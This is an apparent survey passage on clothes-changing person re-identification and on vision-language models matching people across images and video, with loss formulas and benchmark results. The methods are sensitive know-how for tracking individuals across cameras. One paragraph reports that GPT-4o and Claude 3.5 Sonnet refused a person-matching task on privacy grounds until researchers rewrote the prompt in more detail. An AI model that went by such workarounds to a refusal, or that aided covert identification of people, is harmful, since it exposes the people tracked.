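*Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification with RGB Modality Only* (Gu, Chang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the clothes-based adversarial loss (CAL in the earlier table). It adds a second classifier to the network, which predicts the outfit while the usual one identifies the person. Each outfit of each person is a separate class, even if two people wear identical red jackets, so 100 people with three outfits each give 300 classes.

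Each round of training has two steps:

1. The clothes classifier learns to name the outfit from the embedding, while the rest of the network stays fixed.
2. The clothes classifier stays fixed while the rest of the network learns to identify the person and to make that person's outfits harder to tell apart.

The loss for the second step is

$$L_{CA} = -\sum_i \sum_{c} q_i(c)\,\log \frac{z_{ic}}{z_{ic} + \sum_{j \in R_i} z_{ij}}, \qquad z_{ic} = \exp\left(\frac{u_c \cdot f_i}{\tau}\right)$$

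Here $z_{ic}$ measures how well image $i$ fits outfit $c$. It depends on the image's embedding $f_i$, the clothes classifier's weights $u_c$ for that outfit, and a constant $\tau$ that controls how sharply the scores differ. The set $R_i$ contains only other people's outfits, so an image incurs no penalty for resembling another outfit of the same person.

The weight $q_i(c)$ is zero for other people's outfits. If the person has $K$ outfits, it is $1 - \epsilon + \epsilon/K$ for the outfit in the picture and $\epsilon/K$ for each of the others. Gu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so for somebody with two outfits the weights are 0.95 and 0.05. Higher values of $\epsilon$ tended to reduce accuracy when people kept the same clothes.

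Rewarding the network whenever the clothes classifier fails would also force it to discard information about the person, because each outfit class belongs to one person. When Gu and colleagues tried this, rank-1 accuracy on PRCC with changed clothes fell from 45.6% to 19.3%. Their own loss raised it from 45.6% to 55.2%, and raised accuracy on LTCC from 28.1% to 40.1%.

The method needs a label for each outfit. The DeepChange dataset has no such labels, so the researchers used the recording date instead, since people usually wear different clothes on different days. Accuracy on DeepChange still rose from 50.6% to 54.0%. However, the method cannot remove a cue that stays the same across a person's outfits. Most people in the training pictures kept the same shoes when they changed clothes, and maps of the trained network's features still highlight the shoes.

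### Separating identity from clothing with written descriptions

Outfit labels distinguish outfits but don't describe how they look. *DIFFER* (Liang and Rawat, 2025) uses written descriptions instead. For each training picture, a vision-language model describes the person's lasting features, such as build, age and gender, and in separate texts describes changeable features, such as clothing and hair. A language model then merges all the descriptions of each person's lasting features into a single text.

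A text encoder turns these texts into embeddings, and small added layers, called heads, convert the image embedding into a form that the system can compare with each kind of text. Training rewards each picture for matching its own description better than the descriptions of other pictures. For lasting features, the image network and the head both learn to improve the match. For changeable features, the head learns to improve it while the image network learns to make it worse:

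$$\min_{I,\,H_b} L_b, \qquad \max_{I}\,\min_{H_n} L_n$$

$I$ is the image network, $H_b$ and $H_n$ are the heads for lasting and changeable features, and $L_b$ and $L_n$ are the matching errors. A gradient reversal layer between the image network and $H_n$ makes this possible in a single pass. It flips the sign of the correction passed back to the image network during training, so a change that would have made clothing easier to detect makes it harder to detect instead. After training, the matcher needs only the image network.

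When people changed clothes, DIFFER raised rank-1 accuracy from 54.6% to 58.2% on LTCC and from 65.1% to 68.5% on PRCC, compared with the same network trained only to identify people. However, it can separate lasting features from clothing only as well as its training descriptions do. In Liang and Rawat's example, the description of lasting features mentions short, dark hair and glasses, but the description of clothing also mentions the glasses. Training on such a pair would push the network both to keep information about the glasses and to discard it.

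### Treating colour as a separate signal

Pathak and Rawat's method, presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, needs neither outfit labels nor descriptions. It uses a colour histogram, a count of how many pixels fall into each range of colours, which software can compute directly from the picture. They added a colour token to a Vision Transformer, beside the token that identifies the person. The colour token learns to predict the histogram, and a further loss pushes the two tokens' embeddings towards right angles:

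$$L_{DE} = \left| \frac{f_{\text{colour}} \cdot f_{\text{person}}}{\lVert f_{\text{colour}} \rVert \, \lVert f_{\text{person}} \rVert} \right|$$

This is the absolute value of their cosine similarity.

In an ordinary Vision Transformer all the tokens exchange information, so colour could still reach the person token. Pathak and Rawat therefore run the exchange twice in each layer, once between the patches and the person token and once between the patches and the colour token, and average the two results for the patches. This adds about 4% to the computation. Some information still leaks between the two tokens through the shared patches. When they grouped pictures by their colour tokens, some groups contained similar faces or poses instead of similar colours.

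A method meant to suppress colour raised rank-1 accuracy with changed clothes from 44.9% to 47.8% on LTCC and from 61.6% to 66.2% on PRCC. Using outfit labels instead of colours gave 46.3% on LTCC. The method's colour histogram also covers the background and reflects the lighting, so part of the improvement may come from weakening those cues. Similar poses, unusual items such as shorts or a bag, and rare colours such as yellow and red still caused false matches.

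The gains from DIFFER and from colour separation are smaller than the difference between their baselines. Liang and Rawat's baseline scored almost 10 points higher on LTCC than Pathak and Rawat's, although both used large networks from the EVA-02 family. A method's improvement over its own baseline is therefore a better measure of how well it suppresses clothing than its final score.

### Using the face when it is visible

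Kim and colleagues combined face and body recognition in one model, SapiensID, instead of teaching a body matcher to ignore clothes. Its first component, Retina Patch, adjusts the image patches to the size of the person, so that important regions such as the face get consistent coverage. The number of patches therefore varies between pictures, and the second component, the masked recognition model, learns from these varying numbers of patches. The third, the Semantic Attention Head, produces the body-point features described earlier, which make embeddings from different poses comparable.

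Kim and colleagues report that the model is also competitive with systems built only for faces. But its low score on LTCC suggests that the approach depends on a clear view of the face.

### MINER: look-alike people in dissimilar outfits

People in a randomly chosen training batch mostly look different from one another, so a network can often tell them apart by their clothes. MINER, which Nir and colleagues published in October 2026, makes this less likely to work by putting people who look alike in the same batch and showing each of them in two outfits that look as different as possible.

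The method starts with a network that has already learned to process images. It computes an average embedding for each person, and one for each outfit that a person wore in front of each camera. To build a batch, it picks two cameras and lists the people who appeared on both in different clothes. It chooses one of them, $p_s$, at random and draws the others with probability

$$\pi(p \mid p_s) = \frac{e^{s(p,\,p_s)/\tau}}{\sum_{p'} e^{s(p',\,p_s)/\tau}}$$

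where $s$ is the cosine similarity of the two people's average embeddings and $\tau$ is 0.1 in most of the experiments. Someone with a similarity of 0.8 to the first person is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to be drawn next as someone with a similarity of 0.6.

For each person in the batch, the method then draws an outfit $a_q$ from one camera and a different outfit $a_g$ from the other:

$$\pi(a_q, a_g \mid p) = \frac{e^{-s(a_q,\,a_g \mid p)/\tau}}{\sum_{(a'_q,\,a'_g)} e^{-s(a'_q,\,a'_g \mid p)/\tau}}$$

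The minus sign makes pairs of outfits that look less alike more likely to be drawn. A pair with a similarity of 0.3 is about 55 times as likely to be drawn as one with a similarity of 0.7. Random drawing still includes some easier examples. When Nir and colleagues always took the hardest examples instead, rank-1 accuracy fell by 3.7 points on PRCC and by 0.6 points on Celeb-reID-light, a set of paparazzi photographs.

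Suppose the batch contains $m$ people with $n$ images in each of their two outfits. The images from one camera serve as $N = mn$ queries and those from the other as a gallery of the same size. The contrastive loss is

$$L_{\text{query}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j \in M_i} \log P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(S_{ij})}{\sum_{k} \exp(S_{ik})}$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of query $i$ and gallery image $j$, the sum over $k$ covers the whole gallery, and $M_i$ is the set of $n$ gallery images that show the same person as query $i$. The loss falls when a query becomes more similar to the same person in other clothes than to the look-alikes. Training uses the average of this loss and its mirror image, in which the gallery images act as queries.

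Memory limits a batch to 174 images, so including more people leaves fewer images of each. The best split was 5 people with 17 images per outfit on PRCC, but 21 people with 4 on Celeb-reID-light. Using PRCC's split on Celeb-reID-light cost 0.9 points of mAP, and the reverse cost 2.1. MINER sets the split during training from the corrections that the images call for:

$$\frac{m}{n} = \frac{2\,V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{within}}}$$

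$V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much these corrections vary from person to person, and $V_{\text{within}}$ measures how much they vary among images of the same person. On three datasets, the automatic split's mAP was within 0.2 points of the best mAP among the fixed splits tried.

Nir and colleagues added MINER to three existing matchers. The table shows rank-1 accuracy with changed clothes before and after.

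| Matcher | PRCC | LTCC | Celeb-reID-light |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ReID | 17.5% → 29.0% | 17.3% → 32.7% | 12.0% → 21.0% |
| MADE | 61.7% → 71.2% | 44.0% → 47.4% | 66.0% → 68.0% |
| DIFFER | 68.5% → 73.9% | 58.2% → 60.9% | 75.6% → 76.9% |

The average gain was 6.7 points of rank-1 accuracy and 4.6 points of mAP. Much of this came from CLIP-ReID, because it had not been trained for changes of clothes and had the most room to improve. The other two matchers gained an average of about 4 points of rank-1 accuracy.

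Choosing look-alike people for each batch helps more reliably than choosing dissimilar outfits. On PRCC, random batches gave 67.1%, look-alikes alone 72.0%, dissimilar outfits alone 67.5%, and both together 73.6%. People in PRCC have only two outfits each, so there are few outfits to choose from. On Celeb-reID-light, where nobody wears the same outfit twice, dissimilar outfits helped more than look-alikes (76.0% against 75.3%). MINER needs outfit labels and at least two outfits per person, and Nir and colleagues have not tried it on a network trained from scratch.

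### Accuracy when people keep the same clothes

Results so far suggest that a matcher can ignore clothing without doing worse when people haven't changed clothes, even though it gives up a useful cue. PRCC's same-clothes test is too easy to be conclusive, but LTCC's general test is more informative. On the LTCC test, MINER ranked the right person first in 93.8% of searches, compared with 85.0% for DIFFER.

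The general test includes matches in the same clothes as well as matches in different ones. MINER led DIFFER by almost 9 points on that test, but by at most 2.7 points on LTCC when only matches in changed clothes counted, so most of the larger lead probably comes from people in the same clothes.

Gu and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they trained the same network on VC-Clothes with and without their loss. The loss raised rank-1 accuracy from 74.2% to 85.8% when people changed clothes, and from 94.5% to 96.0% when they wore the same ones.

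### A vision-language model as judge

In the candidate-reordering experiment described earlier, which Dominguez-Dager and colleagues published in November 2026, the two matchers were DIFFER and SapiensID. The vision-language model settles their disagreements. The system works as follows:

1. Both matchers rank the gallery. If their top-ranked images show the same person, the system keeps SapiensID's ranking.
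2. If they disagree, the system merges the first eight images from each ranking and removes duplicates.
3. The vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B receives the query and these candidates, each with a printed label, and puts the candidates in order.
4. Its first eight choices go to the top of the final ranking. The rest of the order comes from whichever matcher had found more of those eight.

The researchers tested the system on CHIRLA, a dataset for which seven cameras recorded 22 people in an office over seven months. The participants changed clothes between sessions. Two of the four CHIRLA scenarios compare images from the same session, when a person reappears or moves between cameras, and the other two compare images from different days. None of the three models was trained on CHIRLA. The table gives rank-1 accuracy. "Averaged scores" means a simple combination of the two matchers' similarities,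 without the judge.

| Scenario | Matchers disagree | DIFFER | SapiensID | Averaged scores | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reappearance | 47.0% | 54.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% | 77.4% |
| Several cameras | 54.9% | 52.7% | 61.3% | 64.5% | 76.1% |
| Several cameras, different days | 65.2% | 42.6% | 43.4% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| Long-term | 74.6% | 30.9% | 35.5% | 41.0% | 46.9% |
| Average | 60.4% | 45.1% | 51.4% | 55.0% | 64.4% |

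The judge outperformed the better matcher by an average of 12.9 points. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 9.3 to 16.8 points, because the dataset has so few people, but the judge was clearly ahead in every scenario. The system still ranked the wrong person first in more than half of the long-term searches.

The shortlists explain only part of those errors, because in many of the failed searches the vision-language model was given an image of the right person but ranked somebody else first. In the long-term scenario, the merged shortlist contained the right person 83.9% of the time when the matchers disagreed, and the matchers were right 64.2% of the time when they agreed. If the model had always picked the right person when the shortlist included them, the system would have been right about 79% of the time overall, about 32 points more than it was.

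The judge also requires much more computation than the matchers. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues estimate that running all four tests once took 0.6 quadrillion arithmetic operations for SapiensID, 1.9 quadrillion for DIFFER and 921 quadrillion for the combined system, about 370 times as much as the two matchers need together. Using the judge on every query would have raised the total to 1,409 quadrillion and rank-1 accuracy only to 65.0%. Limiting its use to disagreements lowers mAP by 3.3 points, because the system then leaves the lower part of the other rankings unchanged. With a shortlist of six instead of 16, the system took 594 quadrillion operations and averaged 62.1%.

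In the reappearance scenario, adding a sentence that identified the query image raised accuracy by 4.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the images' position in the prompt. The prompt also told the model not to rely mainly on clothing, but allowed it to consider "fashion style" if unsure. Removing both of these instructions changed accuracy by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. The model may have relied little on clothing anyway, or it may have used it despite the instruction.

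Putting SapiensID's candidates before DIFFER's instead of after them changed the model's first choice in 18 to 31% of the disputed searches, but barely changed average accuracy.

These are closed-set results. The evaluation left out about a quarter of the long-term queries because the gallery did not contain the person or the dataset treats that person as a distractor.

### Whether these methods recognise the person

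Higher scores with changed clothes show that a matcher depends less on the outfit, but not that it relies on lasting features. Gu and colleagues tested this by cutting the head and feet out of the PRCC test pictures. Their network ranked the right person first in 95.9% of searches when the clothes were the same and in 24.5% when they had changed. When trained without the clothes-based loss, it did so in 96.7% and 18.7%.

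The paper concludes that its network detects mainly shape when it looks at the body. The improvement from 18.7% to 24.5% suggests that the training loss made the network use shape more. But its score still dropped 71 points when people changed clothes, which should not happen if it relied mainly on body shape, so it was still recognising mostly the outfit in these pictures.

The rankings of the methods also change between datasets, and not only for SapiensID and DIFFER. The version of MINER that leads Nir and colleagues' comparison on PRCC, with 74.5%, reaches 81.3% on VC-Clothes, about the same as Gu and colleagues' method from 2022. RFLNet scores 16 points lower than this version of MINER on PRCC but has the best score on VC-Clothes, 89.1%. Some reordering is natural because the datasets differ so much, but if the methods had all learned to use the same lasting features, their order should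 be more stable.

A matcher may also use hair when it can no longer rely on clothes. Researchers disagree on whether it should. Gu and colleagues list hairstyle among the features they want their network to learn, while Liang and Rawat try to remove it. He and Wan, who published their method in March 2026, call it a "hairstyle shortcut". They point out that software that separates clothes from the body often labels the face and hair together as "head". A method that erases the clothes and emphasises the head also emphasises the hair.

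The method of He and Wan builds on that of Gu and colleagues. An image generator redraws each person in the training pictures with short, medium and long hair, and training makes the embeddings of these versions more similar. The method also erases part of the clothing but leaves enough to preserve the body's outline. It penalises the network for attending to hair instead of the face and limbs. On PRCC with changed clothes, the redrawn hair alone raised rank-1 accuracy from 55.2% to 61.0%, and the full method reached 65.1%. On LTCC, the full method gained only 1.5 points.

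Liang and Rawat's results also suggest that hair matters. When they removed one changeable feature at a time, removing hair raised accuracy on PRCC from 66.7% to 68.4%, while removing clothing raised it to 67.3%. On LTCC, the two had the same effect. In one example from CHIRLA, the vision-language judge mistakenly treated long hair as a sign that a person was female and moved three correct candidates from second, third and fourth place to ninth, tenth and eleventh.

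None of these experiments measures how many people a matcher fails to recognize after they change their hair. He and Wan used the standard clothes-changing tests, which don't score hairstyle changes separately, so some of their gain may come from more varied training pictures. Researchers could test the effect of hair directly by using He and Wan's image generator to change only the hair in the query image.

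A model's written reasons cannot replace such tests. In *Thinking Before Matching*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to compare two people in words before deciding whether they match. They write that the model does not rely on changeable cues such as clothing colour, yet in one of their examples they credit it with focusing on "identity-related cues like clothes and backpack". Its rank-1 accuracy on PRCC with changed clothes was 46.4%, below that of Gu and colleagues' much smaller network. This may be partly because it judges only the five candidates that a conventional matcher selects.

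The best evidence that a matcher can work from the body comes from a 2026 competition in which the cameras were overhead, so faces were not visible. In one part, the images recorded only depth, not colour. Nir and colleagues adapted MINER to these images, and it ranked the right person first in 97.2% of searches. However, the participants kept the same clothes on, so the shape of a bulky coat could still have helped to identify its wearer.

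## Matching people and belongings across images with vision-language models

A dedicated matcher such as MINER turns each image into an embedding separately and compares the embeddings. A general vision-language model has no embedding made for identity. Instead, the user puts one or more reference images and a query image into a single prompt with a question such as "Is this my bottle?", and the model answers in words.

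### Comparing images inside one prompt

The language model receives the tokens of all the pictures and the question as one sequence. In each layer, attention lets a token take in information from the tokens before it. If two pictures show a mug with a chipped rim, the tokens for the rim in the second picture can draw on those for the rim in the first. The answer depends on many such steps, and the model does not have to produce a similarity score that an engineer could rank or compare with a threshold.

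Asking a vision-language model to write down a similarity score works poorly. *Human Re-ID Meets LVLMs* (Hambarde, Samale and Proença, 2025) reports a test in which four models scored the similarity of images from Market-1501 between 0 and 1. The researchers chose 20 queries, half of which a dedicated network had got wrong, and the 20 most similar gallery images for each. The models gave so many candidates the same score that the researchers could not reliably compute rank-1 accuracy or mAP.

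When OpenAI's GPT-4o compared one pair at a time, its average score was 0.91 for images of the same person and 0.80 for images of different people. With five gallery images in the prompt, the averages were closer, at 0.83 and 0.79. The model also had to answer "same" or "different". In the one-pair test, it answered "same" for 99.2% of the true matches, but only 44.2% of its "same" answers were correct. Its accuracy was 52.6%. Judging from the published figures, about 38% of the pairs were true matches, so always answering "different" would have been right more often.

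Clothing contributed to some of these false matches. In one example, three of the four models judged two different people to be the same person, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited the similar striped clothes. Both at first refused the task on privacy grounds and complied only after Hambarde and colleagues wrote a more detailed prompt. All four models are now old, and the images were deliberately difficult.

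### Errors caused by image order

A vision-language model's answer may depend on which image comes first, whereas cosine similarity does not. In most such models, the second image's tokens can attend to the first image's, but not the reverse, so the model processes a photograph differently depending on its place in the prompt.

Tian, Zou and colleagues (*Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models*, 2025) shuffled the images in questions whose answers did not depend on their order. Nearly 30% of the answers changed between the best and worst orders for most of the open models, and about 25% changed for GPT-4o. They then asked the same question, such as how many cats there were, about each of up to 20 unrelated images. With 20 images, OpenFlamingo, an early open model, was right 36.8% of the time about the first image and 50.2% about the last, compared with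 34.5% for guessing. GPT-4o did worst on images in the middle.

Accuracy became more even when Tian and colleagues allowed two-way attention between images, and also when they removed attention between images entirely. This supports one-way attention as a cause. Blending one-way and two-way attention raised average accuracy by 2 to 3% without retraining.

Newer models are steadier but still sensitive to the order of the images. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, gave 18 models each question with its images in six different orders and counted how often at least one of the six answers differed. They removed questions that referred to an image by its position, which left mostly medical images. The answer changed on 10% of the remaining questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 13% for Claude Opus 4.7, 15% for ChatGPT 5.5, and 24% on average across all 18 models.

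Some of these changes would occur even without reordering, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore also repeated one order six times and subtracted:

$$\Delta_{\text{order}} = F_{\text{different orders}} - F_{\text{same order}}$$

where $F$ is the share of questions with at least one changed answer. On the medical images this gave 10 − 3 = 7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 14 − 10 = 4 points for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the smaller model's changes were therefore not due to order.

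Neither study tested the models on identifying individuals, but the vision-language judge on CHIRLA was also sensitive to order. It did better when told which image was the query, so a model can fail by confusing the images' roles even if it sees each one clearly.

### Ten kinds of person matching

*MMReID-Bench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 general models on ten person re-identification tasks. Each of the 4,142 questions has one query, usually an image, and four gallery images, exactly one of which shows the right person or group. The model must reply with a letter, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The gallery order is random, so a model gains nothing by always favouring one position.

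The table shows the scores of GPT-4.1, the best model on seven of the ten tasks, and which prompts included an instruction to analyse clothing or background.

| Task | GPT-4.1 | Clothing or background in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated people | 99.7% | Clothing |
| Partly hidden people | 99.5% | Background |
| Groups of people | 96.3% | Neither |
| Sketch to photograph | 96.0% | Clothing |
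| Ordinary colour photographs | 92.3% | Clothing |
| Written description to photograph | 82.2% | Neither |
| People in changed clothes | 78.6% | States that the clothes differ |
| Photographs from drones | 76.5% | Background |
| Infrared to colour | 63.1% | Background |
| Thermal to colour | 59.7% | Background |

(The published prompt for partly hidden people is the thermal one, word for word, which is probably a misprint.)

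The highest scores are weak evidence that GPT-4.1 recognised the person. The researchers drew the three wrong candidates from the other people in the dataset and did not select them for similar clothes, so the outfit alone would often have been enough to find the match. Three prompts also told the model to use the outfit. Li and colleagues do not report scores without those instructions, so their effect is unknown. It may be small, since the CHIRLA judge did about equally well with and without its instructions on clothing.

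Testing with changed clothes is fairer, and GPT-4.1 still scored far above chance. But there are only three wrong candidates, and hair, build or apparent sex may be enough to rule them all out. The 78.6% score can't be compared with rank-1 accuracy on PRCC or LTCC, where the gallery is much larger. Li and colleagues also do not explain how they ensured that the clothes differed in every pair.

Infrared and thermal images don't show the colours of clothes, so the low scores are consistent with a model that relies on colour. These images also lose much of the detail in faces and fabrics, which would make the task harder for any method. Li and colleagues examined 162 of GPT-4.1's errors on thermal images and found that the model often focused on minor details. Where several candidates wore puffer jackets, it compared small differences between the jackets and gave too little weight to features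 such as walking posture.

A larger gallery can also reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues varied the gallery size from five to ten images for 100 ordinary colour queries. GPT-4o's accuracy fluctuated but stayed high, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, was 30% less accurate with nine images than with five.

### Look-alike people and objects

In *VLM2-Bench*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) made the wrong candidates harder to rule out. They collected four photographs of each person and paired each with a photograph of someone else that CLIP rated as highly similar. For objects such as pets and cups, they chose wrong candidates that shared some visible features with the right one.

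The benchmark uses the same three tasks for people and objects. In comparison, the model determines whether two images show the same person or object. In counting, it reports how many different people or objects appear in a set of images, and in grouping, it picks out the images that show the same one. A fourth task, for people only, is to describe a video in which a second person replaces the first in a similar scene. In some videos, the first person then returns.

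| Task | Chance | People | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects: comparison | 50.0% | 96.0% | 74.2% | 71.4% |
| Objects: counting | 34.9% | 94.2% | 80.6% | 41.7% |
| Objects: grouping | 25.0% | 91.9% | 57.5% | 47.5% |
| Persons: comparison | 50.0% | 97.1% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Persons: counting | 34.9% | 92.9% | 90.5% | 58.0% |
| Persons: grouping | 25.0% | 91.2% | 47.0% | 69.0% |
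| Persons: video | None given | 100.0% | 66.8% | 46.5% |

A comparison counts as correct only if the model accepts the true statement and rejects its opposite, so a model can't score well by agreeing with everything. The stated chance level of 50% fits a model that guesses but never contradicts itself. A model that guessed each answer independently would get both right only 25% of the time. The counting task gives partial credit for near misses, so its scores are higher than the percentage of exactly correct answers.

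GPT-4o scored 90.5% on counting people but only 50.0% on comparing them. One possible reason is that the model was reluctant to answer, as Hambarde and colleagues found when they asked it whether two images showed the same person. In the videos, most of the models' errors were missing a change of person or describing a returning person as someone new. The next section describes name-swap tests, which examine this problem in longer videos.

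Zhang and colleagues also cropped the images of people to the face, to remove clothing and background, but this helped almost none of the four models they tried. They conclude that the models could not perceive faces well enough. The result also suggests that the models had been getting useful evidence from the clothes, hair or build that the crop removed. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help with people either, perhaps because the differences between two faces are hard to put into words. Cropping to the object, however, improved GPT-4o's results on belongings.

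### A user's companions and possessions

An assistant in smart glasses would need to recognise its owner's friends and belongings over several days. *Personal Visual Context Learning in Large Multimodal Models* (Xue, Baid and colleagues, 2026) introduces Personal-VCL-Bench to test this ability. The benchmark supplies the relevant reference images or clips, so it measures whether a model can use them, not whether it can find them in a long recording.

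Its 2,255 questions come from three collections of first-person video. For person identity, the references show five housemates on the first day of a recording, and the model must say whether a named housemate appears in an image from the sixth or seventh day. For object identity, the references show one of 89 objects, such as a bottle or a chair, and the model must say whether the same object appears in a video. Where possible, the wrong objects are of the same kind as the reference object.

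Other tasks cover relationships between the housemates, the location of an object, or how a cooking step differs from the way the same person usually does it. The last task is to judge whether the same person is wearing the camera. The table gives Gemini 3 Flash's scores under four conditions. For the yes-or-no tasks, the score is the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases, so always giving the same answer scores 50%.

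| Task | Chance | No references | One image or clip | All images or clips | Descriptions of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person identity | 50% | 55.8% | 67.5% | 88.0% | 81.8% |
| Relationships | 25% | 42.4% | 44.0% | 54.4% | 59.2% |
| Object identity | 50% | 49.3% | 82.2% | 82.5% | 82.4% |
| Object location | None given | 64.5% | 85.5% | 82.6% | 79.0% |
| Mistakes in a cooking step | 50% | 57.8% | 68.9% | 67.0% | 54.6% |
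| Changes in a cooking step | 25% | 37.8% | 48.0% | 61.2% | 49.0% |
| Camera wearer | 50% | 49.5% | 52.0% | 55.7% | 55.3% |

More reference images helped all seven models in the main comparison to recognise people. Gemini 3 Flash improved by 20.5 points, probably because five photographs show a person from more angles and in more kinds of light. The extra images barely changed its score on object identity, but that task supplies an average of only 1.42 references per question, so most questions had few or no extra images to add. The object task is therefore poor evidence for the general weakness that Xue and colleagues see in combining several observations.

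The object scores may also partly reflect the surroundings. Xue and colleagues describe no test with the surroundings removed, so a model could sometimes have matched a room or a table instead of a bottle. When locating objects, Gemini 3 Flash found the right one in 64.5% of cases from the name alone, without any reference, presumably because many pictures contained only one object of that kind.

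### When a description works as well as a photograph

Xue and colleagues produced the last column of the table by having each model describe the references and then answer the questions from its own descriptions. The descriptions leave out most of what a photograph shows, yet they often worked as well as the photographs or better. For object identity, Gemini 3 Flash scored the same with either. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, did better with descriptions on people (78.0% against 75.8%) and objects (78.8% against 75.3%).

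Xue and colleagues attribute this to training that favours language over direct visual comparison. On person identity, though, six of the seven models did better with photographs than with descriptions, so they clearly used something in the photographs that their descriptions had missed. The gap was 15 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than 22 for the small Qwen3-VL-8B.

The prompt for describing people asked for hair colour and style, clothing, accessories such as glasses or hats, body type and other distinguishing features. Many of these can change within a week. Someone described on the first day may well be wearing different clothes by the sixth, so the descriptions probably worked because of hair, glasses and build.

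Such features can be enough to tell people apart in a small household. Suppose that a description of hair, glasses and build fits one person in 20. Among four other housemates, it would fit an average of 4 × 1/20 = 0.2 people by accident, so it would usually identify the right person. Among 1,000 strangers, it would fit an average of 50. A high score on five housemates therefore doesn't show that a model could pick the same person out of a crowd, and it also doesn't show whether the model would still recognize a housemate after a haircut.

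### Recognising who is wearing the camera

The camera-wearer test removes most of the easy cues. Six people recorded themselves over several days in a shared apartment. The model receives five clips of one of them performing an action, then a new clip of the same action, and must determine whether the same person is wearing the camera. In the "no" cases, another housemate performs the action in an overlapping part of the apartment. The prompt states that the camera, the apartment, the housemates and the action are not evidence of identity.

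The wearer's face is out of view, so a model has to use the hands, sleeves, jewellery, personal objects and way of moving. The table gives scores for all the models tested. The final column shows the results of a method, described below, that Xue and colleagues tried with three of them.

| Model | No references | Descriptions of all clips | All clips | Organised memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 47.8% | 53.9% | 49.8% | |
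| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0% | 53.8% | 50.2% | |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.8% | 54.5% | 50.0% | |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 49.7% | 55.3% | 62.5% | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.1% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 49.8% | 49.9% | 51.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.5% | 55.3% | 55.7% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.4% | 49.8% | 58.2% | |

A model guessing on all 614 questions would usually score between about 46% and 54%. Four of the eight models scored in that range when given all the clips. Qwen3-VL-8B scored exactly 50.00% with one clip and with five, the score a model gets by always giving the same answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B did better than guessing, but not by enough for a device to rely on them. The uncertainty is larger than the 46% to 54% range suggests, because the questions involve only six people.

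Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.0% when the person was in view, so these scores don't mean that the models can't recognise people. In this test the useful evidence may be a bracelet that is visible briefly in one clip and missing from the next. Housemates also handle many of the same objects. Most of the models received only 16 frames from each clip, which loses much of the movement that might identify somebody. The task is difficult for people too, who got 84.1% right on a sample of 90 questions, not counting the ambiguous ones.

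An answer can be correct without relying on lasting features. The test holds the place and action constant but not the clothing, which Xue and colleagues list among the cues a model may use. When people explained their answers, they cited personal objects 46.3% of the time, appearance 41.5% and behaviour 12.2%. Someone wearing a housemate's bracelet and sweater might therefore mislead people as well as models.

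### Organising the evidence

Part of the models' difficulty lies in how the prompt presents the evidence. Xue and colleagues' remedy, the Agentic Context Bank, replaces a row of clips with an organised memory:

1. The model examines each reference clip and notes separate details of the wearer's appearance, possessions and movements. Each note keeps a link to the frame or stretch of video it came from.
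2. The model compares the new notes with the existing ones and adds, confirms, revises or removes entries.
3. When a question arrives, the model first reads the notes without the pictures. It either answers or asks to see the evidence for particular entries.
4. If it has asked for evidence, it compares those pictures with the new clip and then answers.

Giving Gemini 3 Flash the notes and only the pictures it requested raised its score on the camera-wearer test from 55.7% to 72.8%. It scored 55.3% with the notes alone and 67.9% with the notes and every picture. Unlike in some of the earlier tasks, a description could not replace the image. GPT-5.4-mini asked for pictures in only 2.1% of cases, which may explain why it gained so little.

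When Xue and colleagues changed the order of the reference clips, Gemma 4 31B's score with the memory changed little, from 61.6% to 62.1%. Errors remain when the model relies on a note that it should have checked. In one case, the notes described a bracelet that seemed to match the one in the new clip. The model did not retrieve the picture, which would have shown a different bracelet, and wrongly answered that the wearer was the same.

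The models in this benchmark date from April 2026 or earlier, so stronger ones may do better. *Who Is Ego?* (November 2026) gives a partial update, though on a different camera-wearer task. The model sees a first-person image and an outside view of the same scene, in which numbered boxes mark the candidates, and must choose the one carrying the camera. Open-weight models scored near chance in the study's unseen settings. The task requires no memory of the wearer, because the two views together can reveal where the camera must be. The study's own method, EgoRay, also works for machines, and chose the right quadcopter in 89.5% of cases when several were filming one another.

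## Following a named person through a video

The matching tests in the previous section supplied a photograph or clip of the person to look for. A question about a television episode usually supplies only a name, as in "In what order does Leonard change outfits in this episode?" To answer by following Leonard, a model has to:

1. find the people in the video;
2. work out which of them is Leonard;
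3. recognise him again after each change of clothes;
4. put his outfits in order.

The second step is identity binding, linking a name or description in a question to the right person or object in the picture. The model may get this link from the dialogue, as when somebody says "Leonard, sit down", or from training data, if it has already learned the faces of a famous cast. Binding can also fail when several people speak. According to *Who Says What* (2026), models that process both sound and picture sometimes attribute a line to the wrong visible person in such scenes.

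### The outfit-order task

The question about outfits comes from *InfiniBench* (Ataallah, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of long videos built from films and television series. Software matched the faces in each video to photographs of the cast and saved pictures of each character in chronological order. GPT-4o then described the outfits. For most questions, the wrong options list the same outfits in a different order.

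This makes it possible to answer without knowing who Leonard is. Suppose the options list a green jacket, a brown hoodie and a white bathrobe in different orders. A model can choose correctly by detecting the order in which the three garments appear.

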